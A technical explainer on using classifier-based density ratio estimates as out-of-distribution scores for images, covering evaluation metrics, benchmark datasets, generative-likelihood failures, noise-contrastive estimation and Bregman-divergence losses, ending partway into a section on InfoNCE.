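# Classifier-based density ratio estimates as out-of-distribution scores for images

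## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar images with a density ratio?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). For example, an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles will give a photograph of a house number one of its own labels, often confidently, and a detector can hold the image back before it is classified. One family of detectors scores an image with a density ratio, which is the image's probability density under the ID distribution divided by its density under a second distribution of images, called the reference distribution. A low ratio marks the image as OOD.

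The ratio can come from two separate probability models, or from a single classifier trained to tell familiar (ID) images from reference images. The classifier is much simpler to train, but published results on it conflict. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported detection scores of 86 to 98%, where 50% is chance. Their familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Other measurements with the same reference images were close to 50%.

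### Scores, thresholds and error rates

"Unfamiliar" has two meanings in this literature, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses both. It defines a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) if nearly all of its probability mass lies in a region where the in-distribution (ID) density has essentially none. But it builds its test sets by category. An image is OOD if its true label is not among the classifier's labels, so a blurry dog stays ID for a classifier with a dog class. A density ratio uses no labels. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, and give the example of labeling handwritten digits by whether the hundredth pixel is black. A classifier trained on those labels will learn nothing about digits that a detector could use.

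A detector consists of a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. It accepts the image $x$ as ID when $s(x) \ge \epsilon$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means OOD, but this doesn't change which images rank as more OOD than others.) Raising the threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ID images by mistake, so any single error rate depends on the threshold.

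The usual way to avoid this problem is to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images correctly flagged against the share of ID images wrongly flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images have scores of 5, 4 and 2, and three OOD images have scores of 3, 1 and 0, where higher means more familiar. The ID image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the OOD scores were 6, 4.5 and 3 instead, the ID image would have the higher score in only three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC would drop to 0.33.

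A value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted rather than uninformative. Multiplying every score by −1 turns 0.33 into 0.67, but this only helps if it is known in advance that the OOD images will score too high. The same score can invert the ranking for one OOD set and rank another correctly.

Papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. OpenOOD v1.5 counts OOD images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the OOD images. In the first example, catching all three OOD images takes a threshold just above 3, which also flags the ID image at 2, so the false positive rate is one in three. In the second example, the threshold has to be above 6, which flags every ID image. Counting ID images as the positives instead leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95, so FPR95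 figures from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

### The image sets

Nearly all of this work uses the same few public image datasets. Researchers treat one as ID, train on it, and test against the others after resizing all images to the same shape. Most of the sizes and counts below come from the list of datasets used for the experiments in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019).

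| Image set | Contents | Original format | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 color | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects in finer categories | 32×32 color | 100 | 60,000 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street views | 32×32 color | 10 | 99,289 |
| TinyImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 64×64 color | 200 | 100,000 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28 gray | 10 | 70,000 |
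| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28×28 gray | 10 | 70,000 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 178×218 color | 10,177 people | 182,732 |
| LSUN | Scenes such as bedrooms and churches | Larger color photographs | Varies by subset | Millions |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Web pictures collected under nouns | 32×32 color | 75,062 nouns | 79,302,017 |

Researchers mostly use 80 Million Tiny Images as a source of reference images and seldom as a test set. CIFAR-10 is a relabeled subset of it, so anyone who wants reference images free of CIFAR-10 content has to clean it first. Zhang and colleagues used a cleaned subset of 300,000 images.

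Test sets vary widely in difficulty, and OpenOOD v1.5 sorts them into two groups. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the near-OOD group is CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD group is MNIST, SVHN, Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes), which differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level image statistics. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the far-OOD group is the same, and CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group. This split is still standard, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it unchanged. LSUN and CelebA are in neither group, but by the same criterion they are far-OOD.

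Serrà and colleagues point out that two of the near sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely OOD. The OpenOOD curators removed 1,203 overlapping images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. An AUROC somewhat below 1 on an uncleaned near set may therefore be due as much to this overlap as to the detector.

### Why the density alone disappoints

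The obvious approach is to fit a probability model to the ID images, score each new image by its density under that model, and flag those with low density. This requires no second distribution. Bishop proposed it in 1994, when no model could fit natural images well. By 2018 several could, including Glow, an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise and back, and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Both give exact likelihoods.

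Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, while SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.39. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave the average SVHN image a density some $2^{3300}$ times that of the average CIFAR-10 image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted toward higher values, so outliers did not cause the gap.

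Nalisnick and colleagues also found this failure with PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, and on other dataset pairs, including FashionMNIST as ID with MNIST as OOD (2.96 against 1.83 bits) and CelebA as ID with SVHN as OOD. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. But it was one-sided, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not favor CIFAR-10. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the same inversions for SVHN and MNIST.

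Image simplicity explains much of the pattern. Serrà and colleagues took random-noise images and averaged their pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The log-likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose as the blocks grew. Across a dozen image sets, the likelihoods from CIFAR-10 models had correlations of −0.90 to −0.96 with the compressed file size of the image. File size alone, used as a score, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, close to the 0.083 from the Glow likelihood.

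Flipping the sign of the likelihood score does not fix the problem. In the same experiments, the likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.001 on MNIST and 1.000 on uniform random noise, so a flipped score would detect the digits but miss all the noise. Flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or low did better on SVHN (0.845) but fell to 0.458 on CelebA.

Researchers disagree about the cause of this failure. Some argue that the densities may be right and the detection rule wrong. In many dimensions, the region that holds nearly all the probability, called the typical set, need not be where the density peaks. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the center, yet its samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it. SVHN images could likewise lie in a high-density region that CIFAR-10 samples almost never come from. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this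 explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, because it requires house numbers to be possible draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution, and nobody expects one even in an infinite sample. If they are impossible draws, their true density is zero, a perfect model would detect every one, and the high likelihoods are estimation error. This seems the more natural explanation for SVHN, but it is less compelling for near-OOD sets, where some images could have come from either source.

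### Dividing by a second model

If simplicity inflates the likelihood of an image under any model, dividing by the likelihood under a second model should cancel much of the inflation. Three groups tried versions of this within about a year, each with a different denominator.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, thought of an image as a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They trained one PixelCNN++ model, $p_\theta$, on the ID images, and a second, $p_{\theta_0}$, on the same images after replacing a random fraction of the pixels with other values. The corruption destroys the semantic structure and leaves the background statistics roughly intact. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels:

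$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. By contrast, the log-odds of a binary classifier trained on clean and corrupted FashionMNIST images gave an average AUROC of only 0.455 against MNIST. The corruption rate needs tuning, and for the CIFAR-10 test Ren and colleagues tuned it on gray-scale CIFAR-10 images as a mock OOD set, so the method did use a little information about what OOD images might look like.

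Serrà and colleagues used a lossless compressor in place of a second trained model. A compressor that uses $L(x)$ bits for an image corresponds to a probability model with $p_0(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, so subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood gives a log ratio with its sign reversed. With Glow and the FLIF compressor, this raised detection performance from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.001 to 1.000 on MNIST and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA.

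The near-OOD results were much weaker, at 0.736 on CIFAR-100 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even the 0.736 is somewhat inflated, because the ID images in the comparison were training images. Held-out CIFAR-10 images should score 0.5 against them but scored 0.618, so part of the apparent detection of CIFAR-100 probably reflects only whether the model had trained on the images.

The choice of compressor also mattered. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, even though the numerator was the same in all three cases. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 did best, at 0.974.

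Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) used a general image model as the denominator, a second Glow or PixelCNN-type network trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, replacing a PNG denominator with this model raised the CIFAR-10 against SVHN result from 0.754 to 0.939 for Glow and from 0.823 to 0.944 for the PixelCNN type. CIFAR-100 was again hard to detect, with results of 0.668 and 0.635 respectively.

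Zhang and colleagues offer a reading that covers the compressor and the general-image model alike (they exclude the background model of Ren and colleagues, which rests on splitting the image in two). Write the ID density as a base density reweighted by a positive function,

$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\, s(x)}{Z},$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ covers plausible images generally, $s(x)$ is large for images with ID content, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. Then $s(x)$ is proportional to $p_{\text{ID}}(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)$. The constant multiplies every score equally and drops out of any ranking, so a detector never has to compute it.

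### The best possible ratio, and its stand-in

A result from 1933 explains why a ratio is the right shape for a score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns a choice between two known distributions on the basis of one observation. Applied here: among all detectors that wrongly flag a given share of ID images, the one that catches the most OOD images thresholds

$$r^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}.$$

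This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio has the highest attainable AUROC and the lowest attainable FPR95 for that pair of distributions. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains this for OOD detection.

A toy case shows how scoring by a density ratio differs from scoring by a density. Suppose only three images exist, a, b and c. The ID distribution produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the OOD distribution with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ranking by ID probability puts a on top, although a is also the most common OOD image. The AUROC is 0.395 (ties count half), which is worse than random guessing even though the ID probabilities are exact. The ratios of ID to OOD probability are 0.71, 1.5 and 2, which reverse the order and raise the AUROC to 0.605. No score can do better, because the two distributions overlap so heavily. Zhang,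 Goldstein and Ranganath prove more generally that when the two distributions overlap, a wrong ID model can detect OOD images better than the true one if its errors happen to move it closer to the ratio.

The density ratio is optimal for separating two sources of images, but this optimality does not extend to predicting a classifier's mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they located a classifier's avoidable error on CIFAR-10 test images, and again by how well they detected OOD images. The two rankings were barely correlated (0.18 for near-OOD sets and 0.04 for far-OOD sets).

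The practical obstacle is that $p_{\text{OOD}}$ is unknown in use, although on a benchmark the experimenter sets it by picking a test set. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that, under mild conditions, every score does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution. A score reduces a whole image to one number, so many different images share each value. An OOD distribution can concentrate on a few of the images at each value while leaving the distribution of scores unchanged. Detection therefore requires some assumption about the relevant OOD images.

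A density-ratio detector makes the assumption by putting a reference distribution where $p_{\text{OOD}}$ should be. The cost of a poor stand-in is easy to write down:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)} + \log \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the optimal score. The second term is zero when the reference matches the real OOD distribution, and it doesn't affect the ranking when it is the same for every image. If it varies a lot from image to image, it can put images in the wrong order even though both densities in the detector are exactly right.

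Scoring by density alone is the special case of a density ratio with a uniform reference, where every possible grid of pixels is equally likely. By the lemma, this score is ideal for detecting uniform random noise, and Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 for the plain likelihood on such noise. The same score had an AUROC of 0.083 on images of house numbers, which look nothing like uniform noise.

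## How does a binary classifier estimate a density ratio?

The ratios described so far came from computing two densities and dividing one by the other. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, warn against this in high dimensions because dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify the error in the numerator. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, invoke Vapnik's principle, which advises avoiding density estimation because it is often harder than the recognition problem it is meant to serve. A classifier that separates the two sets of images estimates the ratio directly.

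### From class probabilities to a ratio

Put the ID images and the reference images into one pool, label the ID images 1 and the reference images 0, and train a network to output $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that image $x$ has label 1. Suppose the pool contains $\nu$ reference images for every ID image. Then $x$ turns up with label 1 at a rate proportional to $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and with label 0 at a rate proportional to $\nu\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and Bayes' rule gives

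$$P(y=1\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \nu\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}, \qquad P(y=0\mid x) = \frac{\nu\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \nu\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the denominators. Multiplying by $\nu$ and putting $D(x)$ in place of the true probability leaves

$$\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \approx \nu\,\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}.$$

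This is the logistic estimator. Zhang and colleagues draw equally from both sets, so $\nu = 1$ and their score is simply $D/(1-D)$.

If an image gets $D = 0.9$ and the pool is balanced, the ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If the pool has ten reference images per ID image, the ratio is 90, because the classifier starts from odds of 1 to 10 that an image is ID. An image that is equally probable under both distributions gets $D = 0.5$ in the balanced pool but $D = 1/11$ in the other, so reaching 0.9 there requires a ratio ten times as large.

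Leaving out the factor $\nu$ makes every ratio wrong by the same multiple. This does not change the ranking or the AUROC, but it matters when the threshold depends on the ratio's actual value, for example when flagging every image that is less probable under the ID distribution than under the reference. The relevant $\nu$ is the one in the training batches, so if the training code draws balanced batches from two sets of very different sizes, $\nu$ is 1.

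The derivation assumes that $D(x)$ is close to the true class probability, and the cross-entropy loss is what pushes it there. Write $\eta$ for the true probability of label 1 at $x$. The average loss at $x$ is

$$-\eta \log D - (1-\eta)\log(1-D),$$

and its slope in $D$ is zero only at $D = \eta$. With $\eta = 0.9$, the loss is 0.325 at $D = 0.9$ and 0.470 at $D = 0.99$, so overconfidence costs more than it gains. In a real training set, however, each photograph appears once, with one label. The network never observes that an image is ID nine times in ten and has to infer it from similar images. How it generalizes from one image to another therefore determines the estimate as much as the loss does.

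In practice a network outputs an unbounded number $f(x)$, the logit, and converts it to a probability by $D = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. In these terms the estimator is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \approx f(x) + \log \nu,$$

so the logit is already the log density ratio up to a constant. It is also the safer number to rank by. In single-precision arithmetic $D$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and all images above that point tie.

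The statistical literature before deep learning mostly used a logit that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Sugiyama and colleagues cite Qin's 1998 result that, if the true log ratio has this form, logistic regression has the lowest large-sample variance in a broad class of estimators. If it does not, which they expect in practice, they recommend other losses. They also note that the classification approach is ordinary supervised learning, so cross-validation on held-out images can set the network size and the regularization. This needs no OOD images, but a low held-out loss only shows that the classifier separates ID images from reference images.

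### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, arrived at the same classifier from a different problem, fitting probability models that do not sum to one. It is easy to write down a positive function $p^0(x;\alpha)$ that is large for plausible images and small for others, but turning it into a density means dividing by its total over all possible images. For 32×32 color images with 256 levels per value, this total has $256^{3072}$ terms. Maximum likelihood fails without it, because scaling the function up raises the likelihood of the data without limit.

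Their solution, noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), treats the unknown scale as one more parameter $c$ and fits everything by classification. The experimenter picks a noise distribution with a known density $p_n$, draws $\nu$ noise samples per data point, and builds the classifier out of the model:

$$G(x) = \log p^0(x;\alpha) + c - \log p_n(x), \qquad h(x) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-G(x)}}.$$

Training maximizes

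$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log h(x)] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[\log(1-h(x))].$$

Increasing $c$ makes $h$ larger everywhere, which improves the first term and worsens the second. Once the model is correct up to a constant factor, the two effects balance at the value of $c$ for which the model sums to one, so training doesn't require computing the sum.

*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that with unlimited data and no restriction on the function, the only maximum of $J$ is the true log density. The proof requires the noise to have positive density wherever the data do. If the data lie on the positive half of a line and the noise only on the negative half, a classifier can separate them perfectly without containing any information about the shape of the data density.

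Gutmann and Hyvärinen also derive how the noise affects accuracy. When the noise distribution equals the data distribution and the model is already normalized, the large-sample variance is $1 + 1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood, or 2 times for $\nu = 1$ and 1.1 times for $\nu = 10$. The choice of noise matters less as $\nu$ grows. They recommend noise that is easy to sample, has a density formula and resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance, with as many samples as the computer can handle. They want the noise to resemble the data because very different noise could make the classification too easy for the model to learn much. These variance results assume that the model has the correct form and that the sample is very large relative to the model's size, and a deep network trained on tens of thousands of photographs meets neither condition.

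To recover a density from a trained NCE classifier, one multiplies the estimated ratio by the known $p_n$, as Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024) explain in *Classification Diffusion Models*. An OOD detector usually cannot do this, because its reference is a folder of photographs whose density nobody knows. Without $\log p_n(x)$ there is no way to split $G$ into a model part and a noise part, so the network has to output $G$ as a whole. Writing $f$ for that output,

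$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-f(x)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x)-\log\nu)}},$$

and $-J$ is the cross-entropy of an ordinary binary classifier with logit $f - \log\nu$. NCE has become the logistic estimator, with the correction for class balance inside the formula for the probability instead of after it.

The detector loses nothing by this. Multiplying by $p_n$ would turn the ratio back into an ID density, and even exact ID densities can rank images worse than the ratio does. (InfoNCE, a later loss with a similar name, picks one matching sample out of several candidates and estimates a different ratio in its most common use.)

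### A family of losses with the same optimum

Cross-entropy is one of many losses that recover the ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues put a large group of them into one framework. Let $r^*$ be the true ratio of ID density to reference density, $r$ the estimate, and $\phi$ any smooth, strictly convex function. The Bregman divergence between them is

$$B_\phi(r^*, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\phi(r^*) - \phi(r) - \phi'(r)(r^* - r)\big].$$

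The bracket is the height at $r^*$ of the curve $\phi$ above its tangent line at $r$. For a convex curve this height is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = r^*$.

The formula contains the unknown $r^*$, but training doesn't need to know it. The term $\phi(r^*)$ does not depend on the estimate and can go. Elsewhere $r^*$ appears only as a multiplier inside an average over the reference, and weighting reference images by $r^*$ turns that average into an average over ID images: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[g]$ for any function $g$. This leaves

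$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\phi'(r)\,r - \phi(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\phi'(r)\big],$$

the form in which Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, write it. Both averages can be computed from samples. Choosing $\phi$ fixes the loss, as the table shows (constants omitted).

| Loss | $\phi(t)$ | What training minimizes | Weight $\phi''(t)$ |
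|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (LSIF) | $(t-1)^2/2$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[r]$ | $1$ |
| KLIEP | $t\log t - t$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log r]$ | $1/t$ |
| Logistic | $t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log(1+r)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log\tfrac{r}{1+r}\big]$ | $1/(t(1+t))$ |
| Exponential weight | $e^{2t}/4$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\tfrac12 r e^{2r} - \tfrac14 e^{2r}\big] - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[e^{2r}]$ | $e^{2t}$ |

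LSIF stands for least-squares importance fitting and KLIEP for Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure. The original KLIEP maximizes the average of $\log r$ over ID samples, subject to $r$ averaging one over the reference. The version in the table replaces this constraint with a penalty. The logistic row is the earlier cross-entropy loss with $D = r/(1+r)$ and balanced classes.

Minimizing each loss also gives an estimate of a distance between the two distributions. At the optimum, the least-squares objective equals $-\tfrac12(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(r^*-1)^2]$ is the chi-square divergence. This is why some papers call the least-squares loss the chi-square loss. The KLIEP objective at its optimum equals one minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

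The three classical losses share the optimum $r = p_{\text{ID}}/p_{\text{ref}}$, which we can check by setting the slope of each loss in $r$ to zero at a single image. The least-squares objective is $\tfrac12 p_{\text{ref}}r^2 - p_{\text{ID}}r$, and its slope is zero when $p_{\text{ref}}\,r = p_{\text{ID}}$. The KLIEP slope is zero when $p_{\text{ref}} = p_{\text{ID}}/r$, and the logistic slope is zero when $p_{\text{ref}}/(1+r) = p_{\text{ID}}/(r(1+r))$.

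Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, extended this to almost every loss used to estimate class probabilities. The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only at the true probability. With such a loss and balanced classes, a classifier's expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly half a Bregman divergence between the true density ratio and the estimated one.

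Near $D = 1$, a tiny error in the logistic estimator's probability causes a large error in the ratio. For example, $D = 0.99$ gives a ratio of 99, while $D = 0.999$ gives 999. Menon and Ong's identity limits this problem, because a classifier with a low excess loss also has a low divergence on the ratio scale. The divergence weights errors on that scale differently, as the last column of the table shows.

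### Which ratio values a loss fits best

Menon and Ong show that the divergence $B_\phi$ is a weighted sum of detection mistakes over all thresholds. For each threshold $c$, a detector flags an image when its estimated ratio falls below $c$. The detector makes a mistake when the true ratio $r^*$ and the estimated ratio are on opposite sides of $c$. Each mistake adds $|r^* - c|$ to the sum, multiplied by the weight $\phi''(c)$.

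Least squares gives the thresholds $c = 0.1$ and $c = 10$ equal weight. KLIEP gives the lower threshold 100 times the weight of the higher one, and the logistic loss gives it 1,000 times the weight. A logistic classifier's estimate will therefore tend to have the smallest absolute error for images that are rarer under the ID distribution than under the reference.

Menon and Ong tested this with three losses, each designed to concentrate its weight on ratios within 0.2 of a target value (0.5, 1 or 2). They trained a linear model on 50,000 samples from each of two distributions and measured the errors at every threshold. With each loss, the errors dipped near its target.

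*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from a desired weight to a loss. It derives the form a strictly proper loss must have for a given $\phi$ and a given way of converting the network's output to a ratio, and the conditions under which that loss is convex and so easier to minimize. Zellinger uses this result to construct losses whose weight increases with the ratio, since none of the classical losses has that property. One has the exponential weight $e^{2t}$ in the table. Another set has polynomial weights and includes least squares as its simplest case.

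A one-dimensional example in the paper compares the exponential-weight loss with logistic regression and least squares. The estimates are parabolas that can't match the true ratio everywhere, and they serve as importance weights, which make training samples count more where test samples are common. The weighted regression had a squared error below 0.040 on the numerator distribution when the weights came from the exponential-weight loss, and more than 0.067 when they came from logistic regression. On the denominator distribution, the exponential-weight loss did slightly worse, at 0.798 against 0.778. With only ten samples and little regularization, the least-squares estimates became extremely large, while the exponential-weight estimates stayed moderate but were too flat.

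On real data, Zellinger used the estimated ratios to choose settings for eleven methods that adapt a network to a new domain, in 484 tasks covering text, motion sensors and images. The exponential-weight loss was among the best in 56% of the comparisons, against 23% for least squares and 13% for logistic regression. The gains in accuracy were small. Averaged over the adaptation methods, the largest gain over logistic regression was on product reviews, from 0.774 to 0.789, and the difference on images was at most 0.001.

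The case for estimating large ratios accurately is weaker for OOD detection than for these tasks. Importance weighting uses the numerical value of the ratio, and the largest values dominate the result. A detector uses only the order of the ratios, and the images it should flag have low ones. If a typical ID image has a true ratio of 50, estimating it as 500 does no harm, but estimating an OOD image's ratio as 60 instead of 0.6 ranks it above an ID image correctly estimated at 50. The classical emphasis on small ratios may therefore suit detection better than importance weighting. The exponential weight would also be hard to use on images because their ratios can span many orders of magnitude, and the weight already grows by a factor of about 400 million between $c = 0.1$ and $c = 10$.

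### Outlier detection before deep networks

Outlier detection used classification against a reference sample before NCE was introduced. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) defined anomalies as points where the data density, relative to a reference density, falls below a chosen level, and found them by training a support vector machine to separate the data from reference samples. Because the usual loss of a support vector machine is not strictly proper, the trained classifier shows only which side of one threshold an image falls on, even with unlimited data. Each new level therefore requires another training run with different class weights. A logistic classifier estimates the ratio itself, so one training run is enough for every threshold.

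Hido and colleagues (2008), in *Inlier-Based Outlier Detection via Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, used the ratio itself as the score, in a setting with an unusual reference. They had a clean training set and a batch of test data that might contain outliers, and they divided the training density by the density of the test batch. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch is OOD, this ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x)} = \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon / r_{\text{opt}}(x)},$$

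where $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimal Neyman–Pearson ratio of ID to OOD density. The right-hand side always increases with $r_{\text{opt}}$, so both rank images identically, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The method needs no guess about what the outliers look like, because the reference already contains them. But it can't score a single image on arrival, and when outliers are rare, the two samples are nearly identical and the estimate has little to work with.

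These early estimators used kernels or other fixed features. Nam and Sugiyama (2015) replaced them with convolutional networks and reported that the networks tended to find outlying images better than a kernel method. Their networks were small by later standards. Kato and Teshima argue that because such models were simple, earlier work rarely ran into the overfitting that deep networks show with these losses.

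### When the choice of loss can affect detection

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Every loss in the family has its minimum at the same function $r^*$, and the output $D$, the logit and the ratio are all increasing functions of one another. So all these losses give the same AUROC for a given ID distribution, reference and test set if data is unlimited, the network can represent any function and training finds the minimum. Menon and Ong call the losses "equally good" for estimating the ratio itself under such conditions, but add that we can't expect either enough data or a rich enough model in practice.

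A small example shows how a limited network breaks the tie even with unlimited data. Suppose that only three images exist, equally common in the reference, with true ratios 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5. Suppose also that the network can produce only two functions. Function A gives 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, which has the order right but the largest ratio too low. Function B gives 0.4, 0.1 and 2.5, which has the largest ratio right but swaps the other two images. The Bregman divergence from the truth depends on the loss:

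| Loss | Divergence of A | Divergence of B | Function with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.033 | 0.115 | A |
| KLIEP | 0.092 | 0.139 | A |
| Least squares | 0.167 | 0.030 | B |
| Exponential weight | 7.346 | 0.050 | B |

A separates ID images from reference images with an AUROC of 0.767, the highest possible here, and B does so with an AUROC of 0.733. B has the lower squared error as an estimate of the ratio, so choosing by least squares gives the worse detector.

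On real data, the choice of loss can have a large effect that is hard to predict. In a ranking task on newsgroup posts, Menon and Ong trained the same kind of linear model with different losses and measured average precision, which is higher when the wanted items are ranked near the top. The logistic loss reached 0.149 and least squares 0.235. On a credit dataset, the two were nearly tied at 0.609 and 0.610. In their experiments with importance weights, the exponential loss from boosting had the lowest error on a synthetic problem but the highest on Amazon reviews, where its error was 0.202, compared with 0.158 for using no weights.

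If two studies use the same ID images, reference images and test sets but report very different AUROCs, the loss formula alone cannot explain the difference. The amount of data, the network or the training procedure must be involved, and the loss can matter only through its interaction with these. Class balance also matters only through such interactions. Changing $\nu$ shifts the ideal logit by a constant, which leaves the ideal ranking unchanged, but it changes which errors a real network makes.

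Even with unlimited data, the losses constrain the network only where the ID or reference distribution has some probability, because they all average over images from those two distributions. Gutmann and Hyvärinen need their condition on the noise for a similar reason. In regions where both distributions have zero probability, $r^*$ is zero divided by zero, and two networks that both minimize the loss can give completely different scores. Handwritten digits may well fall in such a region for a detector trained on color photographs. Their scores would then depend on how the network extrapolates, which none of the losses controls.

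## What does InfoNCE estimate, and how is it used to score images?

The logistic estimator classifies one image at a time as ID or reference. InfoNCE is the loss for a multiple-choice version of this task, in which a network has to identify the one "positive" among several candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this loss as part of a method for learning features from unlabeled speech, images and text. The network's output for a candidate is called the critic. At the optimum, the critic equals a log density ratio plus an extra term. The sources of the positive and the other candidates (the negatives) determine which ratio this is and whether the extra term can change the ranking of images.

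### One ID image among reference images

Suppose the positive is an ID image and the $K-1$ negatives are reference images, in random order. If the ID image is in position $z$, the joint density of the candidates is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K\mid z) = p_{\text{ID}}(x_z)\prod_{i\neq z} p_{\text{ref}}(x_i) = r^*(x_z)\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_{\text{ref}}(x_i), \qquad r^* = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

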